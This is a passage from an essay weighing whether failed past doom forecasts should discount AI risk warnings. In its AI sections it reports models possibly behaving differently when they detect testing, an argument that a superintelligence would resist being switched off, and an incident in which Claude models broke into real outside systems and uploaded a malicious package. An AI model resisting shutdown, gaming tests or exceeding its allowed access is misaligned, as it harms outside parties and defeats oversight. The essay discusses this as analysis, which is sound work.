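| Self-sampling only from people who live after five such episodes | 3% | 50% |
| Treating one's own existence as certain | 50% | 50% |

The 6 per cent comes from the doomsday argument. The economist Philip Trammell found a similar gap between the two rules in an example with two planets. He explains that self-sampling starts with a higher estimate of the risk, and survival brings that estimate down only part of the way when other planets may exist.

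One of the two ways to get 50 per cent requires both a very large number of inhabited planets and a decision to compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. Crisford (2022) identified these two requirements in *Against Anthropic Shadow* and found the second very hard to defend. It is unclear what "the same point in history" would mean for aliens. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends so heavily on which observers one counts, and Crisford points out that the anthropic shadow has the same weakness.

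The other way is to treat one's own existence as certain whatever the risk was. Crisford tests this with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving, you should be happy to switch guns for the second round. But players who switch always use the dangerous gun once, so only about one in 1,000 survives both rounds, compared with about half of those who keep the same gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the shadow view in the comments, eventually accepted that it was incoherent to assume survival when estimating the risk but not when deciding what to do.

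### Replies to Thomas

Thomas acknowledges that one step is disputable. Jill is supposed to match her expectations to the known chance of an eruption, but that chance also affects how many people ever exist. If she began without knowing who she was, learning that she is Jill might lead her to consider worlds with fewer people more likely. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chances depended on such puzzles. In the five-episode example, the choice between the two standard rules makes little difference, since they give 3 and 6 per cent at most.

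Rose (2024) found the paper persuasive and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers had taken the anthropic shadow for granted. Trammell called it "remarkably clear and definitive". One commenter objected with a game, but withdrew the objection after simulating it. In the game, Jack draws balls from a jar and dies if he draws a red one. After many rounds, he may draw again or accept a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Every Jack who gets that far has seen only green balls and will want to draw again, even if the jar is dangerous, which seemed to the commenter like a predictable mistake. In the simulation, drawing again was the better policy, because Jacks with safer jars are much more likely to reach the choice.

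A harder objection is that our quiet history might have the same explanation as our living on a habitable planet. Most planets are too hot or too cold for life, but we aren't surprised to live on an exception, since we could not live anywhere else. Trammell replies that both facts are evidence about Earth, which has a suitable atmosphere and few supervolcanoes. We can't infer from them that other planets are equally safe, but the risk we want to estimate is the one on Earth. This answer seems right, and it also explains why the shadow was plausible. The bias is real for someone who uses Earth to estimate how dangerous planets are in general, which was the main subject of Ćirković's 2007 paper.

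### Old hazards and untried ones

Premise 3 is false of extinction warnings, but the record still has some value. Survival is evidence that a hazard is rare if the hazard has had many chances to kill us. Asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, have had at least 200,000 years to wipe out humans. Tegmark and Bostrom note that astronomers have also measured the frequency of impacts and exploding stars directly, which gives evidence that does not depend on our survival.

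Five episodes are much less informative. Surviving them is strong evidence against a risk of 50 per cent per episode, but the chance of surviving all five is 95 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent and 77 per cent if it is 5 per cent, so survivors can hardly tell those two risks apart. How far they should change their minds also depends on how sure they were beforehand. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone in October 1962 who puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis could have led to nuclear war at 25 per cent, and the chance of another equally severe crisis at 4 per cent a year. That makes a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which leaves a 54 per cent chance of 62 years without a war. After those 62 years, someone who had good grounds for the 1 per cent estimate should barely change it, while someone who was guessing should lower it.

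In a conversation with Toby Ord quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, the podcast host Julia Galef said she would have given many of the cold war's near misses a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. But so many escapes in a row would be surprising if those estimates were right, which made her doubt them. With ten near misses at 25 per cent each, the chance of escaping every time would be under 6 per cent.

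Near misses can also show that a danger is greater than survival alone suggests. In the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, a commenter imagined several coins that kill you if they all land heads together. Suppose there are two coins, and you have survived five tosses in which each landed heads at least once, but never both together. If you know that the coins are fair, your risk on the next toss is one in four, however many tosses you have survived. Another participant replied that death has no special role, since the calculation would be the same if two heads won you a diamond. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the general point that this kind of inference applies to anything subject to selection, whether or not it is an observer.

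Survival is not evidence about the risk of a hazard that nobody has faced. With no episodes, the chance of having survived is 100 per cent whether the risk per episode is 50 per cent or 1 per cent, so our estimate of the risk should not change. The shadow view gives the right answer here, but simply because there has been no test. Counting failed warnings can obscure this, because a warning may expire without anyone having run the risk. Nobody built Szilard's cobalt bomb, for example, so we have not survived one. Someone who has eaten bread every day for fifty years has good evidence that bread is safe, but no evidence about a mushroom they found this morning.

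## Applying the record to AI risk

Nobody has yet built an AI that beats the best people at nearly everything, so our survival is no evidence about the risk Yudkowsky warns of. The track-record argument must therefore rely on premise 4, that the new warning resembles the old ones in whatever made them fail.

### The likeness to Ehrlich

Ehrlich wrote that most victims of "the greatest cataclysm in the history of man" had already been born. Pessimists Archive compares this with Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Both men were very sure of themselves, and both wanted drastic measures. Ehrlich urged coercive population control, and Yudkowsky wants governments to track every advanced AI chip and, if necessary, bomb rogue data centres. Recht's criticism of extrapolating trends applies to both Ehrlich and today's AI forecasters.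 Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, asked "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you realise that your reason for expecting it was wrong. Pessimists Archive predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date.

Some of these similarities weaken warnings about AI more than others. Harsh proposed measures aren't evidence that a warning is wrong, but they are a reason to want better evidence before accepting those measures.

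Ehrlich forecast harvests although his specialty was butterflies, whereas some of the people who fear AI helped to create it. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind today's systems, though LeCun thinks the fear is absurd. Experts as a group are far less worried than Yudkowsky. A panel of them gave a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). So expert opinion supports the claim that the risk is serious, but not that doom is nearly certain.

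Ehrlich projected consumption but left out what people would learn. A forecast of AI progress is a projection of what people will learn, so human ingenuity helps make it come true. An optimist can reply that people who predict AI catastrophe still leave out some of that learning, because they assume that research on making AI more powerful will keep succeeding while research on making it safe fails. That is a fair challenge, and it needs an argument in reply.

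In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a machine much cleverer than us with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can read its aims from the numbers. Many different aims could produce good behaviour in training but may lead to different behaviour once the system gains new abilities. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A machine much cleverer than us, with almost any aim other than our welfare, would have a use for the resources we live on and a reason to stop us switching it off.

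None of these steps depends on extrapolating a trend. The most doubtful is the inference that an AI whose aims differ somewhat from ours would kill us, because a small mismatch might be tolerable.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares refuse on principle to give a date. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which will predictably melt even though nobody can say how each molecule will move. Their forecast is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence with present methods. It would fail if such a machine had existed for some years and people were still alive. This answers Brand, but if a very capable AI turned out to be harmless, a believer could still say that it was not yet superintelligent.

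### Escaping AI as people escaped famine

People escaped famine because they could see trouble coming, had time to respond, had a reason to respond, and survived their mistakes. These four conditions probably do not all hold for AI.

An AI's aims don't show up in a price the way a shortage does. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour and often find some, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, a difficulty that plant breeders never had.

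Borlaug had about twenty years, but people disagree about how much time there is to address AI risk. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate will come too late.

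AI companies have some reason to fix faults in their models, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. But they profit from fixing faults that customers notice, not one that would appear only in a system strong enough to overpower its makers. A company that slows down to look for such a fault bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. The makers of CFCs were in much the same position until governments agreed on limits.

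The comparison with famine also supports optimism about AI. Ehrlich knew from recent history that the harm he feared could happen, whereas nobody has ever seen an AI try to exterminate people. If a forecast about a familiar danger was wrong, we might be even more sceptical of forecasts about an unfamiliar one.

### Correcting mistakes as they come

The deepest disagreement is over whether people would survive their mistakes with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they would. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from adopting those products, which is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That would let people learn from small accidents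 and keep control by ordinary means, such as monitoring a system and restricting what it can access.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of learning stops working once an AI could defeat the engineers who study it. Engineers can study weak AIs for as long as they like, but they must be right the first time they apply what they have learned to an AI that could defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers test probes thoroughly on the ground, but some still fail after launch, when nobody can reach them to make repairs. Deutsch's advice to judge institutions by how well they correct mistakes does not help if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

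In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents relevant to this dispute. During four tests of hacking ability, its Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

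Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can read this as an ordinary industrial accident. People made a configuration error, the damage was limited, and the company investigated and published its findings. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares will notice that the models carried on despite having reason to think the targets were real, and will think everyone was lucky that the models could not do anything worse.

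The incidents slightly weaken both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people restricting what an AI can reach, and a company with strong reasons to be careful failed to restrict it. But the feared takeover requires an AI that hides its intentions, and Anthropic found no such concealment in these incidents. The incidents can't show whether a failure by a much stronger system would be survivable.

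Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction now looks doubtful, because Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on conventional forecasting questions. If AI is not limited to about the human level in forecasting, it may not be in planning or strategy either.

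In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon.

### The charge of crying wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that advocates of AI safety had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. An investor at the same event said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

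The investor's claim is poor history. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were horrified when overhead wires electrocuted a lineman in 1889, but these were fears of local harm. Scares about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, are closer to warnings about AI, since a few people thought it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly said that it would not, while AI researchers have given no such reassurance about AI.

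Roose's charge is stronger. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it might help people produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The 2023 open letter asked developers to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4. They ignored it, and nothing terrible happened. Also in 2023, The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Meta had already released one for anyone to download.

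None of these warnings predicted a catastrophe by a date that has now passed. The GPT-2 alarm was about misuse on a modest scale, and the letter and the proposal asked for precautions without saying that disaster would follow if nobody took them. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be five to twenty years away, so it is too early to judge his estimate. The warning about a child conceived in 2022 can't be checked until about 2028, when that child would start kindergarten. But since no catastrophe has happened so far, anyone who thought in 2023 that a model slightly better than GPT-4 might be catastrophic should now think the danger is further off.

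Yudkowsky did make one forecast of doom that has expired, though it was about a different technology. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed his record in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Two years later he thought his own small team might build a superhuman AI, most likely by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a sudden leap in AI by a small group with the right insights. Progress since then has mostly come from large companies spending ever more on computing.

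Garfinkel thought that people in his circle were adopting Yudkowsky's probabilities on trust, and that Yudkowsky's record gave them reason not to. He admitted that his list focused on Yudkowsky's failures. Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before about 2002, and he took AI seriously long before most academics did. Garfinkel's criticism is a good reason not to borrow Yudkowsky's confidence, but, as Garfinkel recognised, it has little force against an argument that readers can examine without trusting Yudkowsky.

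Some defenders of AI warnings cite a track record of their own. Will Petillo, in a passage added to *Memetic Judo #1*, counts only predicted dooms that many relevant experts took seriously. He calls the Malthusian crisis false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war real dangers that people averted or are partly averting. He infers that we should assume by default that the AI danger is real. Petillo says that he worked from memory, and four cases are too few to support a default. The three real dangers also give optimists some comfort, because people have had success against them. A commenter on the same page argued from history that machines usually break down, especially early prototypes, and that their promoters usually promise too much, while a takeover would need a new machine to work almost perfectly against determined opposition.

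### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

For decades, AI enthusiasts predicted human-level machines far too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon saying in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, thought somebody would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by about 2010.

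People have continued to boast about what AI will do. Of the five well-known predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by August 2026, four were wrong. Elon Musk, for example, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, uses that mistake to cast doubt on AI alarm in general.

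Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the past 18 months. The general public underestimated AI progress, as did superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best models had reached 94 per cent by September. In December 2024 the typical AI researcher in a large survey did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026.

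The two scorecards conflict mainly because they select forecasts differently. The Ledger grades "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. Todd compares whole groups of forecasters on the same questions, so his count includes people who expected too little. His design is better for finding out which way people usually err.

Hinton's mistake is also partly of a different kind, because he was forecasting employment. AI can read many scans well, but hospitals still want radiologists. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as evidence that adoption lags behind capability.

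In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose founders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. Some teams argued that people should discount predictions of fast AI progress because earlier predictions had always been too optimistic. According to Rose Hadshar's summary of the tournament, one team singled out Yudkowsky for a "track record of incorrect predictions".

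Forecasters who discounted AI progress on those grounds did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had settled. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached it in July 2025. In 2021, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 per cent or more. Across four AI measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

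Assuming that things will stay roughly as they are is a good rule for most subjects, though it happened to fail on AI. Over all 38 questions, a formula that assumed nothing would change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Both groups of forecasters expected far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was.

Critics of AI have an uneven record too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the forecasts of Zitron, a widely quoted commentator who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent the following year.

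The AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts and graded them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI but that it would probably take longer, so the title was never a firm date.

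Lifland and colleagues' forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters calculated that AI's own contribution was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Forecasts that change this much after one report are not very stable, but these forecasters revise theirs in response to evidence and say how they went wrong, which Ehrlich seldom did.

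### Estimates of extinction

The tournament also asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar gives the median answers, with the last two rows coming from a smaller group who answered a later survey:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
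| AI causes extinction (later group) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 (later group) | 1% | 6% |

Those who gave low figures stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara alone, and an AI might see no reason to hunt down remote villagers who pose no threat to it. People would also fight back. Those who gave higher figures answered that an AI would need to succeed only once, and that it might invent weapons nobody has thought of or make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project.

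Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk of extinction, which could reflect good judgement or just familiarity with the other participants. When the settled questions were later scored, people's accuracy had almost no relation to how likely they thought extinction was.

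*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views where they faced little risk of embarrassment. This may be true, but the same pattern would appear if those people were right that the danger comes from machines nobody has built yet.

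### Why fast progress does not confirm doom

A forecast of doom by a given date combines two forecasts. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems:

probability of doom = probability of superhuman AI × probability of doom if it arrives

Suppose that Anna and Ben each give superhuman AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. Anna thinks it would have a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Ben thinks 90 per cent. Their overall estimates of the risk are therefore 1 and 45 per cent. If superhuman AI then arrives, both should double their estimates, to 2 and 90 per cent. But its arrival does not support Ben's view over Anna's, because they thought it equally likely.

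The tournament's answers show a similar pattern. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate to 1 per cent and the experts' to 6, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the people who forecast rapid progress were completely right. The forecasters who did well in Todd's count also disagree about danger. *AI 2027*, which warns of the worst outcomes, did well, and so did the company leaders, who are building the technology.

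Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities would support the fear of an AI catastrophe only if the theory behind that fear predicted something that rival theories did not. Fast progress alone does not distinguish between the theories. It would be much more useful to have evidence about whether models keep the aims people try to give them as they become more capable.

The second factor in the formula has no track record. Von Foerster's population forecast went untested because its condition lapsed. The condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast has not been met yet, but it may be. Skill at ordinary forecasting does not guarantee skill at conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast from four leading AI models is a 12.3 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, more than double what the experts gave. In the institute's tests, an AI model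 matched superforecasters on ordinary questions in July 2026, but Alexander lists conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do.

### Betting on the end of the world

Simon and Ehrlich could bet on metal prices because both expected to be alive to collect. Someone who bets that AI will end the world cannot collect after winning. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan partly solved this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

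The bet works like a loan. If the world survives, Caplan doubles his money in 13 years, a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, since 1.055 multiplied by itself 13 times is roughly 2. A person who could otherwise borrow at 2 per cent above inflation would repay about $129 on a $100 loan. Such a person should prefer the bet only if:

(1 − p) × $200 < $129

Here *p* is the probability that AI ends the world before the bet's deadline, and the condition holds when *p* is above about 35 per cent. For someone who normally borrows at 5.5 per cent above inflation, the bet is attractive at any probability above zero. So we can infer little from the terms about what either man believes unless we also know his borrowing rate.

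Larger stakes would make such a bet even harder to arrange. Few people would lend a million dollars without collateral to a borrower who expects everyone to be dead before the debt is due. A pessimist who wins would also have only the years before the catastrophe to spend the money.

Bets on AI capability have none of these problems. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would be able to earn A's on five of his six economics exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them two months later, and he said he would probably lose.

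The best substitute for betting on catastrophe would be an earlier sign that both sides accept as informative. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks looking for one with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would end humanity or permanently ruin civilisation by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's was 20 per cent. Both groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by then, but the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans appeared.

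One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The incidents at Anthropic come close, but those models were carrying out an assigned task and were not trying to escape control. Even a clear answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a sceptic and a worried participant, typically 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

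## The costs of false alarms and of ignored warnings

Governments must decide what to do about a possible AI catastrophe even if sceptics and worried forecasters never agree on how likely it is. Step 6 of the track-record argument is that costly precaution is unwarranted because the new warning is probably false. Defenders of this step often cite India and China, where governments that feared overpopulation ran campaigns that did terrible harm. Pessimists Archive blames Ehrlich's ideas for both campaigns.

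### India's sterilisation campaign

In June 1975, after a court convicted her of electoral malpractice, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, took charge of population control. In *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, Singh and Vincent (2026) count 8.3 million sterilisations in 1976–77, including 6.2 million vasectomies, about four times as many as in the previous year.

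Every Indian state had a sterilization quota. Some states withheld teachers' pay until they were sterilized or persuaded enough other people to be. The Association for Asian Studies' *India* describes policemen seizing poor men at railway stations, regardless of age or marital status. In Muzaffarnagar, police shot dead 25 people who resisted. The Wilson Quarterly's *How did the 'population control' movement go so terribly wrong?* (2008) gives the official death toll from botched operations as 1,774.

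The sterilisation campaign seems to have done little to slow population growth. Singh and Vincent compared the districts where sterilisations rose most with the others and found no evidence that coercion had reduced fertility. Their method would miss an equal fall in every district, but if coercion worked, heavier coercion should have reduced fertility further. They also found that murders rose by 17 per cent in the harder-hit districts relative to the others, a difference that lasted for decades. That finding is less certain because officials did not choose the districts at random.

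Ehrlich bears some responsibility. In *The Population Bomb* he wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* reports that he did not see himself as responsible for the abuses and had not advocated the brutality. But it is hard to see how a government could have sterilised millions of unwilling men without brutality.

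But India had started its family planning programme in the early 1950s, and foreigners were pressing it to do more before Ehrlich wrote anything on the subject. In *The Emergency Package*, Prakash quotes a mid-1960s observer who said the Indian government "does whatever the Ford Foundation says it should do" on family planning. President Johnson held back food aid in 1965 after reading a study by the economist Stephen Enke, who claimed that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or a contraceptive coil did 250 times as much for development as other aid.

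Ehrlich mostly made an existing fear popular. The Wilson Quarterly says that American money poured in after his book, and mentions a budget that grew 20-fold in the three years to 1969. But according to Smithsonian magazine, the book became a best-seller only after Ehrlich appeared on television in February 1970, so it can't explain much of that growth. The World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation between 1972 and 1980, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the campaign.

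The Gandhis had their own aims. According to the Association for Asian Studies essay, Sanjay wanted a quick success to strengthen his hold on the ruling Congress party, whereas Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, thinks the government meant sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty. Either way, the government could use so much force only because it had jailed its opponents and censored the press. Tamil Nadu and Kerala did not enforce the policy, despite the same forecasts. When Indira Gandhi held an election in 1977, Congress lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most. The forecasters and donors share the blame for the goal and the pressure to reach it, but the Gandhis bear most of the blame for the violence.

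### China's one-child policy

Mao Zedong suggested in 1957 that China should plan births as it planned the production of goods, and in 1965 Premier Zhou Enlai proposed the first national target for population growth (White 2016, *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*). In the 1970s the government enforced limits of two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and, if a woman became pregnant without permission, pressed her to have an abortion.

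Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, show that fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. At least 70 per cent of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child policy began in 1980. The new policy made the coercion worse. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them on women who did not want them. Yet fertility did not begin a lasting fall until the end of the 1980s.

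The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2003) traces the core ideas of China's one-child policy to the West and points to the Club of Rome, which had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how those ideas reached China through Song Jian, a leading missile scientist who had encountered Western writing about global limits while travelling abroad. Song and his colleagues then calculated that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, which would require close to one child per couple. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the leadership adopted the policy after Song and an economist warned that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080. That figure assumed that women would go on having three children each, although they were already having fewer.

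In *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (The Seneca Effect, 2022), Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, disputes Greenhalgh's account. Greenhalgh had described a 1978 engineering congress in Helsinki as heavily influenced by the Club of Rome's ideas. Bardi checked the proceedings, which cover 294 papers, and found neither a presentation on population growth nor Song's name. He adds that Song's graph extrapolates birth rates, which anyone could do with pencil and paper, and that Song cited a British manifesto, *Blueprint for Survival*, instead of the Club of Rome. But a reader replied that the manifesto's lead author had seen an early copy of *The Limits to Growth* and wrote the manifesto in response.

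Bardi is probably right that Song did not copy the model, but Song could have taken the idea of a fixed limit from it without using its equations. The policy was also stricter than the book's stable future, which had an average of two children per family. Whyte, Wang and Cai say that Chinese leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because they wanted faster growth in income per person. So Song's forecast probably helped the leaders choose one child over two and defend the choice as science. China had been using the means of enforcing that choice for years before he made any forecast.

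Chinese officials later claimed that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced this number to a study that extended the slow 1950–70 decline in birth rates in a straight line, as though nothing else would have reduced them. This gave 338 million births prevented between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the figure and moved the starting date to 1980. They were defending the policy with the same kind of extrapolation that had made the forecasts of famine wrong. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study which found that a two-child limit and marriage at 25 would have met the official population target.

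### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule for deciding whether to take a precaution is to act when

probability of the harm × avoidable loss > cost of acting

The avoidable loss is the part of the harm that the precaution would prevent. If India's campaign did not reduce fertility, it could not have prevented a famine, so it would have failed this test even if famine had been certain. The rule also requires counting all the precaution's drawbacks, including the wrong done to people forced into an operation, which many would say no forecast could justify.

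Suppose an engineer warns that a dam may burst and destroy a town worth $1 billion. If she has a good record, the townspeople put the probability at 5 per cent. If she has often been wrong, they put it at 0.5 per cent. Three precautions are available, each of which would prevent the whole loss:

| Precaution | Cost | Worth it at 5%? | Worth it at 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the weak spot | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |
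| Drain the reservoir | $20 million | Yes | No |
| Move the town | $600 million | No | No |

At a probability of 5 per cent the expected loss is $50 million, and at 0.5 per cent it is $5 million. The engineer's poor record makes the danger seem a tenth as likely, but it changes only the decision about whether to drain the reservoir. At either probability, the repair is worth doing and moving the town is not. Anyone who argues that failed warnings justify inaction therefore also needs to say what the precaution would cost.

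### What optimists and pessimists add to the rule

Optimists reply that people tend not to count the victims of precaution, such as patients who went without health care because of fears about population growth. In 1969 McNamara said that the World Bank would not finance health care unless it was closely tied to population control, because health care increased the population by lowering the death rate. Holding back technology may also leave people helpless against other dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) cites an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raises the risk at first, because richer societies spend more on safety.

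The rule can also justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. The rule would then justify a precaution that kills a million people if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can measure so small a change, or even tell whether the precaution would raise the risk instead. This is a good objection to acting on tiny, made-up probabilities, but a much weaker one against someone who has reasons for estimating the risk at several per cent.

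Pessimists reply that some losses can't be corrected afterwards. A gamble that triples your money 60 per cent of the time and otherwise takes all of it returns an average of 1.8 times your stake each round. But if you stake everything ten times in a row, your chance of having anything left is 0.6 per cent. Losing in the first round also takes away every later opportunity to bet, and a fair use of the rule has to count that.

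Precautions can also do permanent harm. Surgeons in India were not reversing vasectomies in 1976, and China's low birth rate did not recover when the government ended the one-child limit. But Indian voters could remove Indira Gandhi, and Chinese officials could change the policy. Extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake, which is a reason to give it extra, though not unlimited, weight.

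### A pause in AI development

Nick Bostrom, who had earlier helped to develop the anthropic shadow, makes the most detailed case against a long delay. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that success would give them 1,400. Building it at once, rather than never, would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies:

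(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

Building superintelligence today and never building it are rarely the only options, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He finds that the best delay is usually at most a few years, but longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

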